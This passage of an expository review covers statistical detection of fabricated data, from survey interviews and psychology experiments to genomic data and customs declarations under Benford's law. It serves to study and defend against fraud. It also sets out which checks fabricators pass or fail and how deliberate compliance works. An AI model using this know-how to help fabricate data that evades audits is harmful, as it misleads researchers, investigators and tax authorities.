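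None of this shows how many of the flagged surveys were fabricated. The higher rate outside the OECD could mean more fabrication there, or more agreement among the people interviewed. Kuriakose and Robbins didn't name the flagged surveys, on the advice of editors worried about legal action. The data and the program were public, so outsiders could look for the near-copies, but only by checking the surveys one by one. Gelman thought the researchers should have published the names, but guessed that the near-copies would be strong evidence of at least some duplication.

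One of Gelman's readers tried to work out what scores to expect without fraud. A fair comparison would have to keep the natural similarities between people and remove only those due to copying, and he couldn't find a way to do that. This lack of reference data was the underlying issue in the dispute.

### After the cutoff became public

Kuriakose and Robbins published the cutoff and a free program that calculates the scores, so anyone who copies interviews can check the result before handing it in. Robbins said in a talk that by 2018 international survey projects were using the program widely, and that it had identified suspect interviewers, data-entry staff who cut corners and companies that had fabricated data on a large scale. So some people who copied interviews didn't stay below the cutoff, though Robbins didn't say whether they copied them before or after the cutoff was published.

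Robbins gives no evidence that others adapted. He says that fabricators weigh the risk of being caught, which makes adaptation plausible, but he doesn't compare surveys from before and after publication. If many people were adjusting copies to pass the check, recent surveys might contain unusually many respondents just below the 85% cutoff. Each answer changed to stay below the cutoff can also break one of the relations between answers that make a copy convincing.

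The Venezuelan survey provides little evidence of adaptation, even though fieldwork began in November 2016, months after the dispute, and Castorena and colleagues found that every fabricated interview scored below the 85% cutoff. The interviewers invented these interviews one at a time instead of copying rows from a file, so there was no reason to expect near-copies. The fabricated interviews also scored slightly higher than the matching real ones, which the researchers attribute to imitation of real answers. They don't suggest that the interviewers knew about the cutoff.

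Other researchers have since looked for near-copies with the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions that two interviews answer differently. In *Detecting Fabricated Interviews Using the Hamming Distance*, Blasius and Sausen use it to look for fabrication by survey companies' employees as well as interviewers. The Hamming distance contains the same information as the share of matching answers, so it doesn't make it easier to tell copied interviews from interviews with people who agree.

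### Combining many signs of fabrication

Researchers can combine several weak measures instead of relying on one. *How to Catch a Falsifier* (Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova, 2022) did this with a 2016 survey of refugees in Germany. Three of the survey's 98 interviewers had fabricated interviews, and one of them had invented all 289 of her personal interviews.

The researchers calculated 32 indicators for each interviewer, based on how they expected a fabricator to save time without attracting attention. Suspicious signs included short interviews, many answers in the middle of the scale, few skipped questions and missing telephone numbers. A lack of rounded numbers was also suspicious, because real respondents often round their income or working hours, as the insurance customers did with their mileage.

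They then measured how many standard deviations each interviewer was from the average on each indicator and added up the results. Five interviewers had totals more than two standard deviations above the average. They were the three fabricators and two honest interviewers who had each completed fewer than five interviews. The false-positive rate was 2%. The result depended heavily on the threshold, and at 2.25 standard deviations the method missed two of the three fabricators.

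The test may also make the method look better than it is. Routine checks had exposed the first fabricator, but investigators had found the other two partly through statistical methods. A fabricator whose data looked normal would probably have escaped those methods too, and so would count as honest in this study. Schwanhäuser and colleagues also warn that they tested only one survey, and that interviewers who invent just part of an interview are harder to catch.

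Many of the indicators would do little to detect copying, because a copied interview contains a real person's skipped questions, rounded numbers and extreme answers, and so looks normal. Duration could still help if the computer records it during the interview, because it depends on what the interviewer did as well as on the answers.

### Checking that the interview took place

Someone who copies a row of answers gets a real respondent's full interview without spending an hour with a second respondent. Time stamps record when the interviewer opened each question, so a copied row either has none of its own or has the same ones as the original. An interviewer who types the old answers in again creates new time stamps, but they show only how long the typing took, with no time for reading the questions aloud or thinking about them.

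Schwanhäuser and colleagues concluded that time measures were especially important. Their joint analysis ranked two measures of interview length first and second, but those two overlap so much that the ranking is hard to interpret. When they examined each indicator separately, the same measures ranked sixth and seventh, behind signs such as too many answers in the middle of the scale.

Fabricators aren't always fast, either. Bredl and colleagues describe three who worked on an American survey of drug use. One was much faster than the honest interviewers, but the other two were much slower, so a search for short interviews would have missed them. The share of their supposed respondents who had used various drugs exposed them, but a copied interview would have had realistic answers to those questions.

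Recordings are harder to fake. Simmons and colleagues suggest recording random parts of an interview to check that two people are talking and that the same respondent answers throughout. In Venezuela, the researchers recorded parts of each interview and tracked the interviewers' locations. They also had the device take photographs, one of which showed an interviewer in bed.

The Venezuelan interviewers knew from their training that they were being monitored, and they knew that colleagues had lost their jobs for fabricating interviews, but more than half of them still fabricated interviews. Castorena and colleagues report that interviewers on their surveys have discussed how to avoid location tracking and have disguised their voices to play the respondent. The auditors caught these attempts, but nobody knows how many others succeeded.

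Contacting respondents again is the most direct check, because a copied interview has no second respondent who could confirm it. This is expensive, so survey companies usually contact only a sample, which statistical signs can help them choose. Bredl and colleagues cite an American health survey in which repeat interviews exposed 3 of 83 interviewers whose data looked unusual (3.6%), compared with 0.2% when staff chose at random. The check can be wrong, since some respondents forget that they took part.

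A full repeat interview also shows whether the answers are stable. One interviewer in the German panel invented interviews two years in a row. He kept each person's sex and year of birth the same, but his respondents' satisfaction with their health, work, income and other areas correlated at only 0.08 on average from one year to the next, compared with 0.42 for all interviewers.

Schräpler and Wagner suggest that clever interviewers don't fabricate panel interviews, because they know that someone will visit the household again. The nine interviewers who did fabricate them were all working on the panel for the first time and may not have realised how easily staff could find invented interviews.

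Repetition is less useful if the interviewer can reuse a household's earlier answers. The American Current Population Survey interviews households every month, often by telephone, and an investigation in the 1980s found that experienced interviewers in particular had fabricated data. The investigators thought these interviewers could often fill in the new answers correctly by copying the same household's answers from the previous month.

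The German panel avoided this weakness by having somebody else check. After interviewers invented 2.4% of the personal interviews in its 1998 sample, the panel contacted every household in its next sample, in 2000, to confirm who lived there. Staff found that only 0.1% of the personal interviews in the 2000 sample were invented. The new check may have deterred fabricators, but the 2000 sample also had different households and perhaps more experienced interviewers.

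## Experiments in which researchers were paid to fake data well

Much of the evidence on fraud checks comes from fabricators who were caught. Researchers can avoid this bias by commissioning fake data. Mosimann and colleagues had subjects fake lottery numbers, but those subjects had no hypothesis to support. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) paid researchers to invent results for two well-known psychology experiments, then tried to distinguish the invented results from real ones.

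The participants knew that their data would be checked for fabrication with statistical methods, but not which ones. In each study, the three participants whose fabrication was hardest to detect earned a bonus.

### Invented averages and spreads

One study used the anchoring effect, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the classic experiment, people first said whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given figure, then estimated the share. Those given 10% estimated 25% on average, and those given 65% estimated 45%.

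The participants invented results for four anchoring questions: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. For each, they had to supply an average and a standard deviation (SD) for four groups of 25 people, namely men and women who had seen a low or a high number. The results had to show an anchoring effect that was the same for both sexes, and no overall difference between the sexes. A spreadsheet ran the significance tests as they typed and displayed a tick when a result met these requirements.

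The researchers invited 1,000 psychologists who had recently published a paper, and 39 supplied fabricated data. Each of the 39 could claim a $30 gift card, with another $50 for the three best. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments and published the data. These data are unlikely to be fabricated, because many people shared the work and none had much to gain.

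One of the tests examined the results that were supposed to show no effect. As Carlisle's baseline test does for trials, it looked for groups so alike that their p-values are too close to 1. Fisher had devised a way of combining p-values that detects too many small ones. The reversed Fisher method detects too many large ones:

χ² = −2 × sum of ln(1 − (p − t)/(1 − t))

The sum covers every p-value above a threshold t, which is 0.05 if the investigator wants only nonsignificant results. With four p-values, the sum averages 8 by chance and exceeds 20.1 only 1% of the time. The values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a sum of 6.1, while four values of 0.95 give 23.6. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015), a conference contribution, had proposed the method for groups whose averages or spreads are too similar. Five comparisons from Fujii's fabricated trials give a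 sum of 19.3, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

The test failed on the paid fabricators' data. Its AUROC was 0.501 for the differences between men and women and 0.516 for the differences in how strongly the anchor affected them. At the 1% threshold, the comparison of men and women flagged 12 of the 39 fake data sets but also 6 of the 36 genuine ones, a false-positive rate of 17% instead of 1%. This may be because the formula assumes that the four results in a data set are independent, and they perhaps were not.

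Hartgerink and colleagues suggest that the method failed because participants could see these results on the screen. The method had worked in the Stapel case, where the suspicious similarity was between the averages of experiments in different papers. A fabricator working on one experiment at a time would not have seen that pattern.

Simonsohn's check for SDs that are too similar did better, but only after the researchers changed their plan. The preregistered version treated all 16 SDs in a data set as estimates of the same spread, although some were for distances in miles and others for numbers of babies. One form ranked the genuine data as more suspicious in about three out of four pairs, and another flagged all 75 data sets. The researchers then compared only groups that had answered the same question after seeing the same number. The best version had an AUROC of 0.827, and at the 1% threshold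 it caught 9 of the 39 fakes without flagging any genuine data.

That version was the best of 28, so it would probably do worse on new data. Even a check with a true false-positive rate of 8% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 36 genuine data sets. That version also missed 30 of the 39 fakes.

The researchers changed their plan too late to affect the bonuses, which they awarded using a combined score that included the flawed comparison of SDs and had an AUROC of 0.58. The score flagged 19 fakes and 16 genuine data sets, so the "best fabricators" may have won largely by luck.

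### Effects that were too large

Effect size was a simpler clue to fabrication. Hartgerink and colleagues measured it as a correlation, r, whose square is the share of the variation in people's estimates that the anchor explains. The median r was 0.891 in the fabricated data and 0.661 in the genuine data, which means the anchor explained roughly 79% and 44% of the variation, respectively. Depending on the question, 54% to 67% of the fabricated effects were larger than the effect in any of the 36 laboratories.

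But the AUROC was only about 0.74, which means the remaining fabricated effects were mostly smaller than the typical genuine one. Some participants overshot and others undershot, and a check that looks only for large effects misses those who undershot.

Eleven participants said they had used a random number generator, and their effects were more realistic. The average AUROC for effect size was 0.60 for their data and 0.80 for everyone else's. The gap was smaller for the best test of SDs, where the figures were 0.78 and 0.85. These groups are small. Participants also chose their own methods, so those who used generators may have known more about statistics.

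Too large an effect doesn't require an exaggerated difference between the averages. Suppose 25 people react 100 milliseconds more slowly in one condition than in the other, and the SD of that slowdown from person to person is 100 milliseconds. The t-statistic, which divides the average difference by its uncertainty, is 100/(100/√25) = 5. The effect size follows from

r² = t² / (t² + 24)

and is about 0.71. If a fabricator invents the same average slowdown but makes people too alike, with an SD of 50 milliseconds, t doubles to 10 and r rises to 0.90. A reader who saw only the two averages would have no reason to object.

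### Invented reaction times

In the other study, participants faked data on individual people doing the Stroop task. In this task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word names a different colour. Each participant invented an average reaction time and an SD for each of 25 people, for both matching and mismatching words, 100 numbers in all. The genuine data came from 21 groups in a later Many Labs project.

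The researchers first invited 80 Dutch and Flemish psychologists who had published on the Stroop task, but only two took part. A wider invitation to psychologists at Dutch universities brought the total to 28. Each received 100 euros, with another 100 for the top three. Participants could work on their data until an interview in which they explained how they had fabricated the data.

The table gives the AUROC for each kind of check in the two studies. A range covers several versions of the same check.

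| Check | Anchoring (39 fakes, 36 genuine) | Stroop (28 fakes, 21 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| First digits (Benford's law) | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Relations between averages and SDs | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Size of the effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Variation among the SDs | 0.26–0.83 | 1.00 |

Benford's law made genuine average reaction times look more suspicious than invented ones. The researchers had expected the law to fail here. Nobody reacts in under 50 milliseconds and few people take longer than two seconds, so genuine averages cluster in a narrow range and depart far from the law. The invented averages were higher and more spread out, which brought them closer to it. The test flagged the averages in all 49 data sets, and ranking the sets by how far they departed from the law would have put the genuine ones at the top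 of the list of suspects almost every time.

The investigators expected the last digits to give the fakes away, but the terminal-digit test never flagged more than 2 of the 28 fake data sets, and it flagged up to 2 of the 21 genuine ones. Mosimann and colleagues had predicted that fabricators would neglect the last digits, but in this study the last digits of the fakes were close to evenly distributed when pooled. The nine participants who did not use random number generators passed about as easily as the 19 who did.

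However, the test had little chance of success because it examined only 25 numbers at a time, and the researchers' own rule of thumb was to use at least 50. With 25 numbers, a fabricator who avoided two of the ten final digits and chose evenly at random among the other eight would score 15 on average, still below the 5% threshold of 16.9. The result is a reason not to use the test on small data sets, but it is weaker evidence about how the test performs on long lists of numbers.

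Relations between variables were more informative. In real reaction times, people with higher averages usually also have higher SDs. The researchers calculated this correlation in each genuine data set and measured how far each fake was from the normal range. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 for matching words and 0.83 for mismatching ones. Checking whether people who were slow in one condition were also slow in the other gave 0.71, but the same check on SDs gave only 0.55, so some relations were much harder to fake than others.

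Effect size distinguished fabricated from genuine data with an AUROC of 0.981, and only 3 of the 28 fabricated effects were within the range of the genuine ones. The SDs separated the two groups completely. Real people differ a great deal in how consistent their reaction times are, but the fabricators made their invented people too similar in this respect. Hartgerink and colleagues warn that the perfect separation is probably specific to this sample. Neither the effect-size comparison nor the measure of variation they used for the SDs was in the registered plan. They chose that measure because it had done well in the anchoring study.

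Random number generators made no consistent difference this time. The AUROC for effect size was 0.985 for participants who used them and 0.974 for those who did not, and every participant's fabrication could be detected from the SDs. A generator can supply realistic chance variation, but the user still has to specify the effect size and how much people differ, and if those are wrong, the numbers will vary around the wrong values.

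Combining checks did not help either. Ten tests combined on the Stroop data had an AUROC of 0.959, lower than that of the SDs alone, because they included the four tests of last digits. In the anchoring study, no combination did better than 0.684. A fake can look normal in most respects, so requiring several checks to agree would let many fakes through.

### Why the checks needed genuine data

The perfect score for the SDs depended entirely on having genuine data for comparison. The test also produces a p-value from a theoretical model of how SDs vary by chance, and every p-value was 0.006 or less, for both genuine and fabricated data. Without the Many Labs data, an investigator using the usual 5% threshold would have accused all 21 genuine groups along with the 28 fabricators. Combining ten tests would have led to the same result.

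This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If genuine data sets have p-values between 0.001 and 0.006 and fakes have values below 0.001, the ranking is perfect, but the 5% threshold flags every data set, genuine or fake. The theoretical model evidently didn't describe real reaction times well enough to set a threshold. Researchers can use a large collection of genuine data to set one instead, but no such collection exists for most research questions.

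Hartgerink and colleagues therefore recommend comparing suspicious results with data on the same effect, and they refuse to give general cut-off values for their tests. They also object to large-scale screening with methods that nobody has validated on genuine data, citing Carlisle's survey of about 5,000 trials as an example.

Published studies are a poor substitute for projects like Many Labs as a baseline for spotting fabricated effects. Journals prefer striking results, so the effects they publish tend to be too large. Fabricated effects are also too large, so they may look normal beside published ones. Effect size would be a weak sign of fabrication in a field where honest researchers publish only their most impressive findings.

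### What the fabricators tried

The interviews about the Stroop data are a rare account of fabrication by people with no reason to hide it. Besides the 19 who used random number generators, some participants said they based their fakes on real data from Many Labs or other public sources because they expected this to make detection harder. The investigators did not test whether it helped. But the standard deviations separated every fake data set from every genuine one, so these participants' methods didn't preserve the variation between people.

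Fabricators who use public data also risk an investigator recognising the source, as LaCour's case showed. Hartgerink and colleagues argue that fakes based on public data are easier to expose than fakes based on data nobody else can see.

The interview transcripts are public, but no one has used them to produce a systematic account of which strategies worked. Hartgerink planned to compare the participants' strategies in *Understanding data fabrication* but abandoned the project for lack of time.

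Some critics considered it unethical to ask researchers to fabricate data. Hartgerink and colleagues replied that hardly anyone knows how researchers fabricate data, so they could not simulate it realistically, and that the known cases are a biased sample. After the anchoring study, they reminded participants that professional organisations condemn fabrication. Some participants had felt uneasy at the start, but none contacted the researchers later to say the task had troubled them.

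The participants may not resemble real fabricators. Only about 4% of the psychologists invited to the anchoring study took part, and a bonus of $50 or 100 euros is a small incentive compared with a career. Someone who fabricates a paper may spend months on it and usually knows the subject well, whereas nearly all the participants in the Stroop study came from the wider invitation and may have known it less well. But these participants had been warned about statistical checks, and many real fabricators may never think about such checks.

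The participants also never got to try again after learning which checks had caught them, unlike the language models in later experiments. The experiments therefore measure how well the checks work against people who expect some statistical test but have to guess which, not how well they would work once fabricators had read the results. The effect-size check is probably the most vulnerable of the successful ones, because an effect size is a single number that papers routinely report, whereas realistic differences between people involve the whole data set.

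### Fakes generated by software

Psychologists who type 32 or 100 numbers into a spreadsheet are a poor model for fabrication in fields where one sample contains thousands of measurements. Bradshaw and Payne (2021) studied one such field in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*. Their genuine data recorded gains and losses in the number of copies of 17,156 genes in 100 tumours. They programmed a computer to make fake tumour data in three ways.

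The simplest method was to pick a random value for each gene between the lowest and highest in the real data. Resampling gave each gene a value from a randomly chosen real tumour, which preserved each gene's marginal distribution. Imputation used software designed to fill gaps in data. Starting with a real tumour, the software replaced the values bit by bit with predictions based on the rest of the data, until none of the original values remained.

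The three kinds of fake data differed in how well they preserved relationships between genes. Two of the genes are neighbours on the same chromosome, so a tumour that duplicates or loses that stretch of DNA changes both. Their values had a correlation of 1.0 in the real tumours. That correlation disappeared in the random and resampled data but was still 0.97 in the imputed data.

Bradshaw and Payne trained five standard machine-learning programs on labelled data from 50 real and 25 fake tumours, then tested them on another 50 real and 25 fake ones. They repeated this 50 times with new fakes. The programs used either the values for all the genes or just 20 numbers per tumour, the frequencies of the digits 0 to 9 in each of the first two decimal places. The table gives the average accuracy of the worst and the best program.

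| How the fakes were made | Accuracy with gene values | Accuracy with digit frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Random values within each gene's range | 72–98% | 97–100% |
| Resampling | 58–74% | 85–99% |
| Imputation | 66–100% | 96–100% |

A program that called every tumour genuine would be right 67% of the time, so the programs learned little from the gene values of the resampled fakes. The fakes did contain broken relations between genes, but 75 examples are very few for learning how 17,156 genes are related.

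Imputed fakes were easier to detect than resampled ones, even though they preserved the relations between genes much better. Four of the five programs recognised every imputed fake from the gene values. The paper doesn't explain why. Gap-filling software predicts likely values, which tend to be smoother than real measurements, so the programs may have detected that smoothness.

Digit analysis worked here but failed in the Stroop study, where chi-square tests compared digits with a fixed law. These programs instead learned from labelled examples how the digits of real and fake tumours differed. They also had thousands of numbers per tumour, although the best two stayed above 95% accuracy on the imputed fakes with as few as 20 genes.

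In the real data, digit frequencies varied more from one tumour to the next than in any of the fakes. This may be because duplicating a long stretch of DNA gives many neighbouring genes nearly the same value, which makes that value's digits unusually common in that tumour. Resampling mixes values from many tumours and evens this out. If this explanation is right, digit frequencies helped detect the fakes because they reflected relations between genes, which would also explain how 20 digit frequencies could reveal more than 17,156 gene values.

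These figures are probably too optimistic for a real investigation. Bradshaw and Payne trained each program on fakes made in the same way as those it had to detect, but an investigator rarely has labelled examples of a fabricator's earlier work. They also tried to test their method on retracted papers, but the data were often missing, incomplete or in unusable formats.

They also worried about helping fabricators, and wrote that they would not have published a ready-to-use tool because it could let a fabricator measure the quality of a fake. Hartgerink and colleagues did publish their tests as free software. They reasoned that secrecy would protect fabricators who found a way around the checks, because fewer people could investigate, but they accepted that openness might start a contest between fabricators and detectors.

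### The same checks on retracted papers

People who faked data in papers that were later retracted did so for their own purposes, with much more at stake than a gift card. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 other papers matched by journal, year and subject.

Effect size was again the most useful sign. Crone measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The median was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. Crone had enough data to compare 36 retracted papers individually with their matched controls, and 19 of the retracted papers (53%) had significantly larger effects.

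It isn't clear how many honest papers would fail the same comparison, because Crone did not test the controls against each other. The test also produces significant results too easily, because it treats all the effects in a paper as independent when they often come from the same experiment. The results also depend on the choice of reference data. A survey of more than 147,000 correlations in published research found a median equivalent to a d of about 0.32, and by that standard the effects in the control papers look inflated too.

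The other checks found almost nothing. The reversed Fisher method flagged none of the retracted papers and about 3% of the controls. However, the method is meant for results that should show no effect, and Crone applied it to every p-value a program could extract from a paper, including those for predicted effects.

GRIM, the test for impossible averages, passed 98.0% of the averages in the retracted papers and 98.5% of those in the controls. GRIMMER, its companion for SDs, passed 97.6% and 98.5%. A simple explanation for the high pass rates in the retracted papers is that many of these fabricators invented complete data sets and let software calculate the averages, as Stapel did. Crone, who often had to estimate group sizes by dividing the total number of participants by the number of groups, suggests that errors in these estimates may have hidden some problems. But a wrong group size usually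 makes a possible average look impossible, so such errors would be more likely to add failures than to hide them.

Stapel's papers may have affected the results considerably. Most of the retracted papers are from social and personality psychology and appeared between 2005 and 2015, and Crone notes that Stapel has many retractions in these fields. The committees that investigated him had treated unusually large effects as a warning sign. To the extent that large effects helped get papers retracted, we should expect retracted papers to have large effects, so the comparison makes the check look better than it would on undetected fakes.

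The retracted papers also had fewer statistical reporting errors. Statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other figures an author reports, found errors in 5.9% of their tests, compared with 9.3% in the control papers. Errors that changed whether a result was significant appeared in 0.9% and 1.8% of tests, respectively. Crone suggests that fabricators may check their reporting closely to avoid suspicion. But the program could read only 34 of the retracted papers, and if several were by the same person, that author's careful reporting could account for much of the difference.

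## Traders who know Benford's law and the tests built against them

The psychologists whom Hartgerink and colleagues paid to fake data expected statistical checks but had to guess which ones. Dishonest importers have less to guess, because customs researchers have published how they compare declared values with Benford's law. In 2026, some of these researchers also published a test aimed at traders who already know about that comparison.

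Importers declare the value of each shipment, and the duty is often a percentage of it, so declaring too little saves them money. In 2016 customs duties brought more than 20 billion euros into the EU budget. Full investigations take a long time, so customs offices need a way to decide which traders to audit.

### Digit tests for importers

A shipment's value is a price times a quantity, and values calculated this way tend to follow Benford's law, especially when a trader deals in many different goods. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018), in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade*, measured how many goods are enough for the law to hold. They simulated honest traders by drawing prices and quantities at random from a year of Italian customs declarations. They then ran the usual chi-square test on the first digits, with a threshold that should flag 1% of honest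 traders.

Among honest traders with 500 transactions, the test flagged 1.0% of those with 500 different goods, 1.6% of those with 100, 6.2% of those with 20 and 13.2% of those with only one. Among those with a single good, the rate rose from 5.3% for traders with 50 transactions to 13.2% for those with 500, because a larger sample makes innocent departures from Benford's law easier to detect. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest relying on Benford's law only if a trader has at least one good for every five transactions. For other traders, they set the threshold by simulating honest traders with the same numbers of goods and transactions.

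The researchers illustrated the method with an Italian importer who had made 648 declarations for 38 products. Investigators had found two of the declarations to be false. Plots of price against quantity for the trader's main products showed no clear anomaly, but the chi-square statistic for the first digits was 62.6, and only 1% of comparable simulated traders scored above 27.3. The researchers suspected that more than two declarations were false.

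The method relied on the assumptions that data close to Benford's law are hard to fabricate and that fraudsters prefer simpler patterns. In one simulation, traders with 200 transactions invented half of their values, making every pair of leading digits equally likely in the invented values. The first-digit test caught about 80% of these traders. Cerioli and colleagues warned that no statistical procedure, including their own, could have much power against fabricated data that still follow the law.

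By then, anyone interested in customs fraud could have read about the check. A few months earlier, Demir and Javorcik (2018) had published a column called *Using Benford's Law to detect tax fraud in international trade*. The law later appeared in a Netflix series and in *Scientific American*.

The one suspected case of deliberate compliance comes from Russian election results. Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) discuss it in their *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, written for the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe. The political scientists Kalinin and Mebane found that the average second digit was almost exactly what Benford's law predicts, and the average last digit was almost exactly what an even spread predicts. They considered this too close a match to be natural and argued that the fraudsters had left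 it as a deliberate signature. But with enough election results and predictions to compare, a few near-perfect matches will occur by chance.

### A trader who gets the first digit right

In *Statistical Detection of Adversarial Compliance With Benford's Law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically one form that customs data from a trader who knows the law might take, and develop tests for it. Two of the four authors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which studies customs fraud. The paper is the published version of *Robust inference under Benford's law*.

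The analysis uses the significand, the number left after moving the decimal point to just behind the first nonzero digit. Declared values of €4,730 and €47.30 both have the significand 4.73. Its whole part, 4, is the first digit, and its fractional part, 0.73, contains all the later digits.

In the full form of Benford's law, the probability that a significand is below s is log₁₀ s, for any s from 1 to 10. About 30.1% of significands are therefore below 2, which is the familiar share of leading 1s, and 17.6% are below 1.5. So about 58% of the numbers that begin with 1 have significands below 1.5.

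In the "manipulated-Benford" model, the trader's first digits follow Benford's law exactly, but the later digits come from an unrelated source. The model leaves that source unspecified because an investigator can't know how a trader makes up those digits.

The first-digit test therefore flags this trader no more often than an honest one, however many declarations customs collects.

The fractional parts still contain evidence, because small ones are more common than large ones in honest data. The share below a cut-off u is

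F(u) = log₁₀(1 + u/1) + log₁₀(1 + u/2) + … + log₁₀(1 + u/9)

with one term for each possible first digit. For u = 0.5 the sum is 54.7%. Someone who makes up later digits without thinking about this might spread them evenly, and then only 50% would be below 0.5.

Suppose a customs analyst has 500 values from one trader, and their first digits fit the law well. The analyst counts the fractional parts below 0.5, which belong to the values whose second digit is 0 to 4. An honest trader should have about 274 of these, give or take 11, and a trader who spread the later digits evenly should have about 250. A count of 251 gives the analyst some reason for suspicion, but about 2% of honest traders would have a count that low. A count of 1,004 out of 2,000 values is the same share but much stronger evidence, because honest traders should have about 1,094, give or take 22, and only about one in 35,000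 would have 1,004 or fewer.

A trader who takes later digits from a source unrelated to the first digit departs from Benford's law, even if those later digits look genuine on their own. In honest data, the first digit and the fractional part (the later digits read as a decimal) have a correlation of about 0.056, because the preference for small fractional parts is strongest after a leading 1 and almost disappears after a leading 9, where 51% are below 0.5. The trader's figures lack this correlation, but it is so weak that an analyst would need roughly 2,500 values for an 80% chance of noticing that it was missing, even with a 5% false-positive rate.

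### Two tests in one

Barabesi and colleagues propose two main tests of the later digits. The first extends the analyst's count to every possible cut-off u, comparing the observed share of fractional parts below u with F(u) and taking the largest gap. For 500 genuine values, this gap exceeds 7.2 percentage points only 1% of the time. Evenly spread later digits produce a true gap of at most 4.7 points, so the test flags them only when chance widens the gap by a few more points.

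The second test uses a less familiar consequence of Benford's law, which is that when values are grouped by first digit, the significands in each group add up to about the same total. Fewer numbers begin with the higher digits, but their significands are large enough to make up the difference. Among 10,000 genuine values, about 3,010 begin with 1 and have significands that average 1.443, while about 458 begin with 9 and have significands that average 9.49. Each group adds up to about 4,340. If the trader spreads the later digits evenly, the significands that begin with 1 average 1.5 and add up to about 4,515 instead.

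An existing statistic measures how far the nine totals depart from the values predicted by Benford's law, but it also depends on the first digits. The researchers subtract the ordinary first-digit statistic from it. They found that, for honest data, passing the first-digit test has almost no effect on how often the remainder is large. An analyst who finds nothing with the first-digit test can therefore run the new test without adjusting the threshold.

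The better test depends on the source of the later digits. With 500 values and evenly spread later digits, the largest-gap test has a power of about 36% and the test of the totals about 60%. For some other sources, the largest-gap test has more power. The researchers therefore run both tests and use the smaller p-value. Because running two tests gives two chances of a false alarm, the smaller p-value must be below about 0.006 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%.

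### How much the new test detects

The researchers simulated 5,000 data sets for each of several sources of later digits. The table shows the share of data sets that each test flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%. Some sources are lognormal, a common model for economic amounts in which the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation of those logarithms.

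| Source of the later digits | First-digit test, 500 values | Test of first two digits, 500 values | Combined test, 200 values | Combined test, 500 values | Combined test, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (evenly spread) | 0.9% | 4.2% | 19.1% | 55.9% | 89.7% |
| Lognormal (0.3) | 1.1% | 45.1% | 74.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Lognormal (0.4) | 1.0% | 9.6% | 25.5% | 70.2% | 97.1% |
| Lognormal (0.5) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.1% | 24.1% | 56.4% |
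| Lognormal (0.6) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 18.4% |

The first-digit test flags about 1% in every row, as the theory predicts. Testing the first two digits together, which auditors often recommend when they have enough data, helps little. That test compares 90 pairs of digits at once, so a small shift towards higher second digits is hard to distinguish from the random variation across all the pairs.

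The combined test is much better, but its power varies greatly. With 500 values, it detects nearly all the fabricators in the easiest lognormal case and fewer than one in twelve in the hardest. The numbers in the hardest case are more spread out, which brings their later digits close to Benford's law without any effort by the trader. This leaves little for the test to detect, so its power is only 18% even with 1,000 values.

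These figures probably overstate how well the test would do in practice, because every value in the simulated data sets is fabricated, whereas a real trader may falsify only some declarations. In the 2018 simulations, the power of the first-digit test against traders with 200 transactions fell from about 80% to less than 10% when the share of invented values dropped from half to a fifth. The new test would presumably lose power in a similar way.

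Honest rounding can also cause false alarms. If a trader rounds every value down to two significant digits, such as €4,700, the combined test flags nearly every honest set of 500 values. With three significant digits, the false-positive rate is 1.6%, close to the intended 1%. The researchers solve this by setting a separate threshold for each trader. To set it, they simulate values that follow Benford's law, round as many of them as the trader did, and see how extreme the test results become.

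### Operators A and B

Barabesi and colleagues also applied the tests to declarations from two real traders, whom they call Operator A and Operator B. In *Anomaly detection under Benford's law*, a conference summary of the work, Cerioli, Perrotta and colleagues describe both as suspicious operators whom investigators in an EU member state had already analysed.

Operator A declared 290 distinct values. Their first digits fit Benford's law well, with a p-value of about 0.6, and the test of the first two digits gave 0.19. The new tests all gave p-values well below 0.01, and the one on the totals gave a p-value below 0.0001. Rounding does not explain this, since only seven of the values had three or fewer significant digits and the simulations allowed for them. One of the older methods, the existing measure of the nine totals, had also flagged the data, with a p-value below 0.01.

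Operator B declared 2,298 distinct values. The p-value for their first digits was 0.58, and none of the older tests gave a p-value below 0.15. The largest-gap test, however, gave 0.002, the test of the totals about 0.04, and the combined test 0.004.

The evidence against B is weaker, partly because the p-values are higher. B also traded only about one good for every 20 transactions, far fewer than the one for every five that the 2018 rule recommends. In the 2018 simulations, about 94% of honest traders with 500 transactions in 20 goods passed the first-digit test, so B's pass is not remarkable in itself, though the researchers find such a close fit puzzling for a trader with so few goods. B has many more transactions, which should make a pass less likely, but the simulations did not include traders that large. The small number of goods could also explain why B's later digits don't fit, because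 B's trade may not follow Benford's law even if it is honest.

The number of traders tested also matters. If a customs office ran the combined test on 1,000 honest traders to whom Benford's law applied, about four would have a p-value as low as B's by chance. About one in 10,000 such traders would have a p-value below 0.0001, like A's on the test of the totals.

No one has shown that either operator committed fraud. The researchers say that legitimate features of a business might affect the digits in ways they did not foresee, and they leave it to the authorities to establish whether there was fraud. For example, standard shipment sizes or long contracts at fixed prices might make some values more common than Benford's law predicts.

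Even if some of the values are false, the digits don't show that either trader had heard of Benford's law. Diekmann's students unintentionally produced roughly the pattern that the new test looks for. The new test can therefore catch fabricators who satisfy the first-digit test by accident or on purpose, but it can't distinguish between them.

### After the new test became public

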